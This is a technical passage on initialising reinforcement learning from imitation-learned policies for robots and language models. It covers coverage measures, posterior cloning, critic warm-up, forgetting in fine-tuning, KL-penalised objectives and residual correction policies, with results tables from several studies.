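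For a mixture of this kind, with a slightly smoothed posterior, they prove a performance guarantee of the same order as cloning's. Up to logarithmic factors, the mixture's c is about 1/(A + H) for actions that the demonstrator takes less than about 1/A of the time. This guarantee is weaker for more frequent actions, but those are seldom missing from the recordings. No method that keeps cloning's guarantee on every task can have a c much above 1/A, so the mixture is close to optimal when episodes have no more steps than there are actions.

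### Estimating doubt with an ensemble

Counting doesn't work for a robot, whose actions are continuous and which almost never meets exactly the same state twice. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead measure doubt by how much a group of networks disagree:

1. Make K new datasets by drawing from the demonstrations at random with replacement, so that each dataset repeats some recordings and leaves others out.
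2. Train one network on each dataset to predict the demonstrator's action.
3. For each recorded state, compute the covariance of the K predictions, which describes how far and in which directions they spread.
4. Train the final policy by ordinary cloning, but add fresh random noise with this covariance to the recorded action each time it comes up. A weight, usually 1, sets the strength of the noise.

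Where the networks agree, the noise is close to zero and the method amounts to cloning. The final policy must be able to represent several distinct actions in one state, so it is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action in several steps.

A closely related procedure samples exactly from the posterior when the demonstrator's actions follow a normal distribution, and approximately for other demonstrators. In a test on one task, 100 networks worked best, but the number made little difference unless it was very small or very large. Too much noise lowered the score before and after fine-tuning.

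### Results on simulated and real robots

The first test used best-of-N selection, which can improve a policy without changing its network. The policy runs 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, and a critic learns from the successes and failures. The robot then samples N actions at each state and takes the one the critic rates highest. The table gives success rates in per cent for three simulated arm tasks and the average of 16 kitchen tasks. The noisy clone received the same amount of noise in every state, and the researchers tuned that amount for each task.

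| | Clone, 1,000 runs | Noisy clone, 1,000 | Posterior, 1,000 | Clone, 2,000 runs | Noisy clone, 2,000 | Posterior, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 59.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Can | 70.3 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Square | 44.8 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Kitchen tasks | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.1 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

Before selection, the clone and the posterior policy scored within two percentage points of each other in every row. Their imitation scores therefore did not predict the later gap between them, which was largest on the kitchen tasks. The exception is Can, where uniform noise beat the posterior policy after 1,000 runs. That difference is within experimental error, and the posterior policy was ahead after 2,000 runs, but the result shows that tuned uniform noise can be good enough on a single task.

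Selection can also make a policy worse. The paper lists a 71.0% success rate for the cloned Lift policy before selection, so choosing among its actions with a critic from 1,000 runs apparently lowered its success rate. Part of the posterior policy's lead on Lift comes from avoiding this drop.

Wagenmaker and colleagues then separated two possible reasons for the gain on Lift. The posterior policy could collect better data for the critic, or it could offer a better choice of actions once the critic exists. They used one policy to collect 2,000 runs and either the same or the other policy to propose actions afterwards:

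| Data from | Clone proposes actions | Posterior policy proposes actions |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 68.1 | 82.7 |
| Posterior policy | 29.4 | 81.3 |

The wider choice of actions explains the whole gain. Data from the posterior policy gave no benefit, and hurt when combined with the clone. This mechanism differs from the usual argument for coverage, which is that a broader policy helps by discovering rewards during practice. The experiment can't show which mechanism matters when reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, because the same policy then both collects the data and supplies the actions to choose from.

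The advantage carried over to two such algorithms. DSRL learns which random inputs to feed into the diffusion model, and DPPO changes the model's weights. With DSRL, the posterior start was clearly better than both alternatives on Square, and it needed about half as many samples as the clone to reach 75% success on Lift and Can. With DPPO, it needed about half as many samples on Square. On seven kitchen tasks, DSRL made good progress from the posterior start but failed from the other two starts.

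On a real robot arm, the researchers trained both kinds of policy on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob into a pot. They then used 100 practice runs per task for best-of-N selection and tested each policy 20 times:

| | Clone before | Clone after | Posterior before | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Pick up banana | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

The posterior policy improved more than the clone on both tasks, gaining six successes to the clone's two on the corn task and twelve to the clone's eight on the banana task. However, 20 trials per figure are too few to measure its advantage precisely.

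### Data, training length and type of model

More variety in a cloned policy's actions can make it harder to improve. In *From Prior to Pro*, Sun and Song (2026) studied which clones improve most under a method that leaves the clone unchanged and trains a small second network to correct its actions. They sampled many actions from each clone in states from the demonstrations, then measured good-mode coverage and bad-mode entropy. Good-mode coverage is the share of sampled actions whose value, as estimated by a critic, reaches a set fraction of the demonstrator's return from that state. Bad-mode entropy is how widely the remaining actions are spread. A clone that always fails in the same few ways is easier to repair because the same correction helps each time.

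On Transport, a long two-arm task, a policy cloned from demonstrations by several people of mixed skill succeeded more often than one cloned from skilled operators, and more of its actions were good. But its bad actions were much more varied, and after fine-tuning it performed worse than the other policy.

The length of cloning also affected how much reinforcement learning improved the policy. As cloning went on, the policy's actions became more concentrated, but a smaller share of them were good. Checkpoints from the middle of training improved most because they had lost some of the scattered bad actions and kept most of the good ones. When imitation is the only stage, the last checkpoint can be the best, as Park and Levine found with their simulated arms. Earlier checkpoints are also worth keeping if the policy will be fine-tuned.

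On Transport, increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 towards 150 made fine-tuning faster and its best score higher. Diffusion and flow-matching models, which both turn noise into actions, reached similar scores. The method also improved clones on three real assembly tasks: inserting a gear, screwing in a light bulb and threading a belt around two pulleys.

These measures are better for explaining results than for predicting them, because they depend on a critic that must first be trained on the reward. They also come from a method that stays close to the cloned policy, so coverage may matter less for algorithms that explore more freely.

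Posterior cloning deliberately adds variety, which is consistent with Sun and Song's finding about varied failures if the extra variety falls where it is useful. In a simulated kitchen task, Wagenmaker and colleagues mapped where each policy moved the arm while putting a bowl in a drawer. The posterior policy varied its movements mostly around the bowl, the hardest object to grasp. The clone with uniform noise also disturbed a plate unrelated to the task.

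### Whether language models can sample a right answer

For language models, behavioural cloning on written answers is called supervised fine-tuning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, while pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Of the two imitators from the start of this section, one has a score of 50% on both pass@1 and pass@64, and the other has 10% on pass@1 and 99.9% on pass@64.

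GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more probable. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. When a model is right 1% of the time, 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed, meaning they contain both right and wrong answers. When it is right 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that a run without mixed groups looks just like a slow start. It recommends checking the first groups for differences in reward before letting the run continue.

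In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this dependence with two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly but were not trained on combinations. None produced a right answer to any of 150 test problems with two to four operations, even with 64 samples per problem. The success rates below are averages over three runs of reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct solutions.

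| Model | No examples of combinations: before → after | 100 examples: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

Gemma is only an apparent exception to the rule. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and those few successes were enough to start learning. Coverage should therefore be measured on the problems used for fine-tuning, since a separate test set can miss rare successes. The experiment also shows that knowing every part of a task is not enough if the model never puts the parts together.

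Reinforcement learning can fail to improve a policy that has had too little imitation training. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) started reinforcement learning from several points in supervised training and presented the task to the model in three different ways. When reinforcement learning started after 21% of the supervised steps, the reward stayed at zero in all three versions. When it started after 43%, two of them improved. The third version showed the model only its past actions and not the resulting states. Even when started after all the supervised steps, it never caught up with the best version started after 43%. Changing what the model sees can therefore help more than further imitation.

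### Why supervised loss can mislead

The supervised loss is an average over all answers, while coverage depends on how many answers the model almost never produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = Pr[π_data(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N],

where x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the source of the training data, and π is the trained model. Lower values are better. If the source gives an answer with probability 10% and the model with probability 0.01%, the ratio is 1,000. That answer counts as missed for N = 100 but not for N = 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to do well with about N samples.

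The loss estimates the average logarithm of the same ratio, apart from a constant, so a single missing answer can dominate it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1%. There is a 61% chance that 500 throws contain no heads, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies gives heads a probability of 0. Its expected loss is then infinite, even though its coverage is excellent because it misses only 0.1% of outcomes.

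The paper shows that this is a general pattern. Training on next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss, and for some classes of model the coverage guarantee hardly depends on answer length. In a graph path-finding experiment, the KL divergence from the data distribution fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and the checkpoint with the lowest divergence did not have the best pass@N. These experiments measured repeated sampling and did not include reinforcement learning.

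This result is more optimistic than that of Wagenmaker and colleagues because it averages over answers, while their definition requires the model to cover every action of the demonstrator in every state. A rare answer barely affects the average, so if it is the only correct one, the model can have good coverage of the data and still no chance of earning the reward.

### Which measurements predict the final score

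Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested the predictions with full reinforcement learning runs. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how well three measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted the order of the models' final scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order was exactly right.

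| What differed between the models | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was useful, but the other two measurements were better. Held-out loss is missing from the last two rows because losses on different kinds of examples are not comparable.

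Repeating the same data was one reason pass@1 was misleading. Mistral's score before reinforcement learning kept rising for up to four passes through the examples, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. With the same training budget, though, two passes through half of the examples usually beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Training only on the shortest solutions raised the early score quickly but led to a lower final score than training on a random selection.

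In Park and Levine's robot experiments, held-out loss rose while success stayed the same or improved. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern after supervised training, but the models whose loss had risen most gained less from reinforcement learning. A rising held-out loss can therefore be harmless when the imitator is used without further training, but still indicate that it is a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

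Qwen3-4B didn't fit the pattern. Supervised training raised its score substantially but left the result after reinforcement learning the same or worse, so the correlations exclude this model.

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the supervised loss function instead of the data. They trained 19 models on logic puzzles, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. For one small model, the loss function with the best supervised score led to the worst final score. Pass rates with many samples didn't always match the final ranking either, so the high correlations that Kang and colleagues found for pass@64 may not hold when the training objective changes.

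The paper's method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token in a recorded answer when the model in training would be unlikely to write what follows it. The weight, which multiplies the token's loss, is the probability of the rest of the answer under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Suppose two more tokens follow. If the model that wrote them gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the model in training gives them 0.1 and 0.2, the weight is 0.02 / 0.72, or about 0.03. In practice, PEAR never lets the ratio for a single token fall below 0.92, so the weight becomes very small only when a long run of improbable tokens follows.

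After the same reinforcement learning, PEAR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 35% to 41% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 14% to 39% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the greater difference between the smaller model and the source of its training answers. Before reinforcement learning, PEAR sometimes scored no better than ordinary supervised training.

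Other experiments show both reversals and cases where the early lead lasted:

- *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning for a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of supervised training. The runs from 1 and 16 collapsed, even though the model had a higher pass@1 after 16 passes than after 8. After 16 passes, the probabilities computed by the training software also differed about five times as much from those of the software that generated the answers, so lost variety may not be the only cause.
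- *PriFT* (2026) found that a supervised method called DFT produced a stronger checkpoint than ordinary training but gained less from reinforcement learning, especially in pass@16.
- In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the method with the best start mostly stayed ahead. Weaker starts often gained more on unfamiliar kinds of problems, but not enough to catch up.

A good supervised score is therefore a reasonable first filter and a poor final criterion. All of these models are also much smaller than the strongest current ones, and most of the tasks were mathematics or puzzles. A practical way to choose a checkpoint is to:

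1. Save checkpoints throughout imitation, including early ones.
2. Sample each one many times on the actual fine-tuning tasks. Record pass@1, pass@k and the share of tasks with no success at all.
3. Inspect some of the successful answers. With a yes-or-no question, 64 guesses almost always include the right answer, so a high pass@64 means nothing.
4. Drop any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another one trained on the same kind of data.
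5. If the budget allows, run reinforcement learning to the end from two or three of the remaining checkpoints. Kang and colleagues warn that the fastest early improvement doesn't always lead to the best final score.

### Cloned and adversarial policies as starting points

None of the fine-tuning experiments above started from a policy trained with GAIL or AIRL, so the arguments for choosing adversarial imitation learning or behavioral cloning to train the initial policy are indirect.

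The main argument for starting with adversarial imitation is that the policy can learn to recover from errors. Suppose a wrong door in the corridor led to a side room with a way back. A clone of a flawless demonstrator would have no data on that room, but an adversarial imitator could learn to return from it during its own practice. It would then reach the last room more often, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to learn from.

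The main argument against adversarial training is that it can drop some of the demonstrated ways of doing a task, and fine-tuning may never rediscover one that scores better under the true reward. Behavioural cloning can keep them all, given enough demonstrations and a suitable network.

The closest evidence comes from ValueDICE, which Wagenmaker and colleagues tested as an alternative to cloning. Like GAIL, it matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure, but it produced a much worse starting policy than cloning did. On Lift, it succeeded in 25.5% of episodes before selection and 44.4% after 1,000 runs, compared with 71.0% and 59.4% for the clone. On Can, it reached 41.8% after 2,000 runs, compared with 76.9%. These results are weak evidence about GAIL or AIRL, because ValueDICE learned only from recordings in these tests and had no chance to learn recovery in the environment.

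A cloned policy is the safer default when practice in the environment is limited, since cloning needs no environment steps. Starting from an adversarially trained policy is most promising when mistakes are recoverable, the demonstrations contain few recoveries and a simulator allows plenty of practice. Sampling the adversarial policy repeatedly from the same states before fine-tuning will show whether it still takes each of the demonstrated routes.

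## Switching to the true reward without losing the imitated skill

Fine-tuning can destroy the skill it is supposed to improve. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a cloned policy's score in the dungeon game NetHack fell from 5,218 points to 647 after plain reinforcement learning on the game's score. Two common causes are a critic with wrong values for the true reward and a lack of practice in states the policy rarely reaches.

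### What to keep and what to replace

| Part | At the switch |
|---|---|
| Policy | Keep it, and save a frozen copy for comparison |
| Critic | Replace it with a new one trained on the true reward |
| Discriminator and learned reward | Remove them, or keep them as a small extra term |
| Demonstrations | Keep them, and fill in the true reward for each step |
| Stored practice steps | Recompute their rewards or delete them |
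| States from the imitator's last runs | Save a sample, including states from late in the episode |
| Entropy bonus | Reduce it or switch it off |

The true reward is often 0 for most of an episode. During those stretches, the entropy bonus is the main influence on the policy and pushes it towards random actions. In their NetHack experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues switched the bonus off when they used a method for preserving skills.

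### Why the old critic is wrong

A critic from adversarial imitation estimates future learned reward, which can differ from future true reward even when the policy is good. Suppose GAIL has trained an imitator for the corridor of ten rooms until it matches a demonstrator who picks the right door 80% of the time. D is then 1/2 everywhere, and each step earns 0.69. With γ = 0.9, accurate critics for the two rewards would output:

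| Room | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| Ninth | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| Tenth | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The true values rise towards the exit, but the learned-reward values fall because fewer rewarded steps remain. Suppose one door in the ninth room leads back to the first, and the imitator has almost never taken it. After discounting by one step, the old critic assigns 2.14 to going back and 0.62 to going forward. The correct values are 0.04 and 0.72. Fine-tuning with the old critic would therefore make the agent turn back just before the exit.

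The damage from the critic's errors depends on the algorithm. SAC and similar methods use the critic's output in place of later rewards, so its errors directly change which actions look best. Other methods use the full return and only subtract the critic's output from it, so the errors cancel on average but make each update noisier.

A cloned policy has no critic, and the demonstrations are poor data for training one. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that a critic trained on them would be too optimistic because it would have seen only successes. In the corridor, a critic trained on recordings of a flawless demonstrator would assign the first room a value of 0.39, about nine times its value under the 80% policy.

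### Training a new critic first

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a virtual robot to find a given kind of object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar house. The robot uses a camera and a position sensor and chooses among six actions. An episode succeeds if it stops within a metre of the object in at most 500 steps, and success is the only reward. They switched from cloning to reinforcement learning gradually:

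1. Copy the cloned policy and add a new critic. Set the weights of the critic's last layer close to zero, so that its first outputs are small.
2. Freeze the policy and run it, sampling actions from its probabilities as reinforcement learning will. Train only the critic until its loss stops falling, which took 8 million steps.
3. Over the next 4 million steps, raise the policy's learning rate from 0 to 0.000015 and lower the critic's from 0.00025 to the same value.
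4. Continue training both at that rate. Keep the image-processing layers frozen throughout.

They tested each part of this recipe on a policy cloned from 20,000 human demonstrations, with 300 million steps of fine-tuning. The table gives success rates in houses the robot had not trained in.

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Cloning only | 52.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.6 |
| Critic trained first | 56.7 |
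| Critic first, then gradual rise in the policy's learning rate | 58.2 |
| Critic first, then gradual fall in the critic's learning rate | 59.4 |
| Full recipe | 61.9 |
| Decaying KL penalty, no critic phase | 59.7 |

With plain fine-tuning, the success rate fell rapidly at first and ended only slightly above the clone's. Training the critic first added 3.1 points, and the two learning-rate schedules together added another 5.2, so making the switch gradual mattered at least as much as training the critic first. The critic phase took less than 3% of the training steps.

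The full recipe succeeded more often than plain fine-tuning but scored slightly lower, 27.9 against 28.6, on a measure that also counts the length of the route. The robot's successful routes must therefore have been less direct on average with the full recipe.

In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues used the KL penalty in the last row. It limited the damage from an untrained critic, but it does not correct the critic's values.

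The source of the demonstrations also affected the result. Ramrakhya and colleagues chose three clones that each succeeded in about 48% of episodes in the training houses. After fine-tuning, the clone of human players succeeded in 66.1% of episodes in new houses, compared with 51.3% for the clone of a program that explores systematically and 43.6% for the clone of a program that follows shortest paths. The shortest-path program had a map, so its recordings contained no searching for the robot to copy.

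### Skills that disappear before the agent needs them

An accurate critic does not always keep the policy from losing the imitated skill. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues trained the critic alone for 500 million steps before fine-tuning, and the policy still collapsed.

One network chooses the actions in every state, so an update that improves the agent's choice in the first room also changes its choices in the tenth. Practice in the tenth room would correct any harm, but the 80% policy reaches that room in only 13% of episodes. In a corridor of thirty rooms, it would reach the last one about once in 650 episodes. The agent can therefore lose its skill in the late rooms while it learns the early ones, and the loss will barely affect its average score.

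Wołczyk and colleagues reproduce this in a task with only two trainable numbers, w and b. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of going right is

σ(w · observation + b),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Pretraining covers only the way back. If c is small, w has little effect on the output, so training mostly changes b, which affects both directions.

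For example, suppose c is 0.1 and both numbers start at 0. Pretraining continues until the agent goes left 95% of the time on the way back. Fine-tuning then trains it on the way out until it goes right 95% of the time. On the way back, it now also goes right 94% of the time, so it has lost the original skill. With c = 2, the two situations are easier to tell apart, and the pretrained agent already goes right 85% of the time on the way out. In the paper's experiments, forgetting was worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach the part it had already learned.

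### Four ways to preserve a skill

Wołczyk and colleagues compared four methods:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the network's weights, especially those that strongly affect the initial policy's output.
- Rehearsal penalises the KL divergence between the initial and current policies in stored states from pretraining. (The paper calls this method behavioural cloning.)
- Kickstarting uses the same kind of penalty, but in the states that the current policy visits.
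- Episodic memory keeps old practice steps in the replay buffer, the store of past experience that some algorithms train on.

The NetHack policy was trained on 115 billion recorded steps to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program. It rarely left the first level of the dungeon, though AutoAscend often went deeper. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so the agent has to learn general skills. Each score below is an average over 1,000 games from the end of a run, except the initial policy's score, which comes from earlier work.

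| Training | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 5,218 | – |
| Reinforcement learning from a random start | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with rehearsal | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Kickstarting doubled the initial score, while EWC left the policy worse than before fine-tuning. The comparison omits episodic memory because the reinforcement learning algorithm had no replay buffer.

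The choice of states may not fully explain kickstarting's lead over rehearsal, because kickstarting's penalty also faded during training, halving about every 35,000 updates, while rehearsal's stayed constant. Rehearsal was better, however, at preserving one skill needed later in the game, solving the box-pushing puzzles on a side branch of the dungeon. The stored games contained these puzzles, but the agent never reached them early in fine-tuning, so kickstarting could not protect the skill.

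In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, the researchers pretrained an agent from Room 7 onwards and then had it play from the beginning. The agent took about 20 million steps to reach Room 7. By then, plain fine-tuning had greatly reduced its success there, and that success never fully recovered. Rehearsal and EWC both preserved the skill, and rehearsal led to the highest overall score.

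The last test used a simulated robot arm that had to do four jobs in order. Pretraining had taught it only the last two. Plain fine-tuning did no better than starting from random weights, while with rehearsal the arm completed all four jobs in 80% of episodes. Episodic memory came second and EWC third. Kickstarting failed because it also made the arm copy the pretrained policy in the first two jobs, which that policy had never learned.

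Kickstarting is therefore a good choice when the initial policy behaves sensibly from the start of the episode, as a clone of complete games usually does. Rehearsal is safer when the policy is strongest in states it will not reach for some time. An adversarial imitator has already trained in the environment, so it can rehearse on states from its last runs. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that any of these methods can hinder learning if the initial policy is poor. They did not test models with more than a billion parameters.

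### What to watch in the first updates

Comparing the critic's predictions with the returns of new episodes shows whether the critic is accurate enough to unfreeze the policy. Large errors at particular stages of the episode mean the critic needs more training, even if its average error is small.

Once the policy starts to change, three measurements help to locate a problem:

- The true return, compared with that of the frozen copy. A sharp drop in the first updates suggests a bad critic or too high a learning rate.
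- Success from saved late states. Wołczyk and colleagues measured this in NetHack by loading 200 saved games per level. If success falls there while the overall return is steady, the agent is losing a skill that it will need later.
- The KL divergence from the frozen copy in stored states. A rapid rise without a higher return means that the policy is changing without improving.

If performance drops, it is usually better to return to the frozen copy and change the settings than to wait for a recovery. In PIRLNav, plain fine-tuning recovered but still ended 8.3 points below the full recipe.

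### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned policy π close to a reference policy π₀, usually the initial one. In a single state, the objective is to maximise

J(π) = Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where Q(a) is the value of action a and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes three steps:

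1. Take logarithms of the formula for π* and rearrange to get Q(a) = β log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z.
2. Put this into J. The terms with π₀ cancel, leaving J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).
3. The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this result to language models by treating a whole answer as one action. π₀ then acts as a prior belief, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories. When the formula is instead applied to each step of a multi-step task, Q(a) has to include later rewards minus later penalties.

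For example, suppose the initial policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their values are 0, 0 and 1. The best policy then depends on β:

| β | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 36.4% | 3.6% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 99.6% |

At β = 1, the policy hardly changes, even though only the third action gets any reward. If the third action's initial probability were 0, it would stay at 0 for every β, because 0 · exp(Q/β) is 0. The penalty therefore makes the initial policy's coverage even more important.

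Kickstarting and rehearsal, as Wołczyk and colleagues use them, penalise KL(π₀‖π) instead, which changes the result. With the same numbers, the optimal probability of the third action is 80% at β = 0.2 and 10% at β = 1. This penalty mainly keeps the policy from dropping actions it used to take. It would even allow an action that started with probability 0, although the agent would still have to discover it.

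### Setting and relaxing β

The formula gives a rough starting value for β. Suppose a good action has an initial probability p, and its value exceeds that of all the others by Δ. It reaches a probability of 50% when

β = Δ / log((1 − p) / p).

In the example, this value of β is 0.22. If the good action had started with a probability of one in a million, β would have to be 0.07. Multiplying all rewards by ten requires multiplying β by ten too, so a β from another project is useful only if that project's rewards have a similar scale.

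Nobody knows p and Δ in advance, so the measured KL divergence is a better guide. If the divergence stays near zero and the return does not improve, β is probably too high. If the divergence grows quickly while the return falls, β is too low or the critic is wrong.

A common approach is to start with a strong penalty and gradually reduce it to zero. The penalty protects the policy while the critic is still inaccurate, and reducing it later lets the policy improve further. In the example, a policy trained to the end at β = 0.2 would earn 0.6 on average, while one trained without a penalty could earn 1. Reducing β too early can bring back the original problem, so the late-state tests should continue until the agent regularly reaches those states in normal practice.

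Language models are often an exception, because developers want varied answers as well as high rewards, whereas a robot that only has to insert a gear loses little by settling on one reliable method. Korbak and colleagues show that without a penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, or to several if they tie, even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which reward training made text less fluent or less varied. A permanent penalty prevents this collapse.

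### Using demonstrations during fine-tuning

Demonstrations can also stay in the training data. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws half of every training batch from demonstrations and half from the robot's own practice, so the critic always trains on some successes. Including demonstrations does not change which policy is best if their recorded steps are labeled with true rewards.

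The right share of demonstrations probably depends on the task. Sun and Song reduced the share over time and found that using fewer demonstrations, or none, had little effect on the final result. Removing the demonstrations also seemed to make little difference in one of Ankile and colleagues' simulated tasks, in which a two-armed robot makes coffee.

This method requires an algorithm that can learn from old data. PPO needs fresh runs from the current policy, so demonstrations cannot simply be added to its batches. Storage can also be an obstacle. Ramrakhya and colleagues estimate that the images from their 77,000 demonstrations would take over two terabytes of memory.

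Another option is to add a cloning loss with weight λ to the reinforcement learning loss, similar to the fading cloning loss in GAIL. This works with PPO, but it pulls the policy towards the demonstrator's actions, including the mistakes. Unless λ fades to zero, the final policy is a compromise between the demonstrator's behaviour and the best behaviour. With fading, the demonstrations only influence how training reaches the final policy.

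### Combining the true reward with a discriminator

Instead of switching rewards completely, one can add them together. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, introduced a method called POfD, which uses the reward

r(s, a) − λ log(1 − D(s, a)),

where r is the true reward. (Their D is the probability that a step came from the learner, so they write the last term as −λ log D.) When the true reward is rare, the discriminator's term leads the agent towards states that the demonstrator visited. In simulated movement tasks with sparse rewards, POfD performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with a detailed reward, even with few and imperfect demonstrations.

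A permanent discriminator term can stop the agent from surpassing the demonstrator. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proves that when demonstrations are imperfect, the best policy for the combined objective can differ from the best policy for the true reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0, and the demonstrator takes the better action only 10% of the time. If AIRL's reward is added with a weight of 1, the best policy for the combined objective takes the better action 23% of the time, compared with 94% at a weight of 0.2.

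POfD's extra term is also always positive, so it has GAIL's bias towards long episodes. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an endless series of steps with D = 1/2 would add 6.9 to the discounted return, more than a one-point reward for finishing the task.

Jing and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit on how far the agent's occupancy measure may be from the demonstrator's. Inside the limit, only the true reward affects training. The limit grows by a fixed percentage at each update, so the best policy eventually falls within it. Their method consistently outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks with imperfect demonstrations.

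Sometimes the changed optimum is intentional. *AMP* (2021), the paper that introduced adversarial motion priors, combines a task reward and a discriminator's "style" reward with fixed weights. The task reward specifies what a simulated character should do, such as reach a target, and the style reward specifies how it should move. The style reward isn't removed at the end of training because the style is part of the goal.

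The weights on the imitation and task rewards still need to be chosen carefully. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *PDM* that an imitation reward of log(ρ_E/ρ_π) acts as a KL penalty on the states the robot visits. They warn that too strong a penalty can produce a policy that matches the reference motion's states but does not complete the task. They also describe other recent methods that apply the imitation reward only where it is compatible with the task, or remove the part of its gradient that conflicts with the task reward.

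PDM also changes the reference data. Recorded human motions can be physically impossible for a robot, for instance because the feet slide, and a discriminator can use such flaws to distinguish the recordings from the robot's motion. PDM therefore trains a separate policy to follow the recordings in simulation and uses that policy's motions as the reference. A real robot trained this way climbed obstacles, recovered from disturbances and did a flip on command.

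### Training a correction to a frozen policy

Residual methods, such as the one Sun and Song used, freeze the cloned policy so that it cannot forget anything. They train only a small second network and add its output to the clone's action as a correction. The correction starts close to zero, so the robot behaves like the clone at first. The method also works when the clone is a large model that plans many actions at once, because reinforcement learning only has to adjust the next action.

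Ankile and colleagues tested this on a real humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. After each episode, a person recorded whether the robot had succeeded, and the only reward was 1 for success.

| Task | Clone | After fine-tuning | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a woolly ball into a box | 14% | 64% | 134 episodes, about 15 minutes |
| Pass a package between hands and put it into a box | 23% | 64% | 343 episodes, about 76 minutes |

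Each clone had learned from roughly 900 to 1,000 demonstrations. The researchers compared the two policies from the same starting positions, and the evaluator did not know which was which.

In simulation, the method succeeded almost every time on all five tasks. Without the frozen clone, the same algorithm and demonstrations did well on the easier tasks but failed on the coffee task. Repeatedly cloning the robot's own successful episodes was stable but brought little improvement. Ankile and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came mostly from a lack of precision, which copying successes does little to fix.

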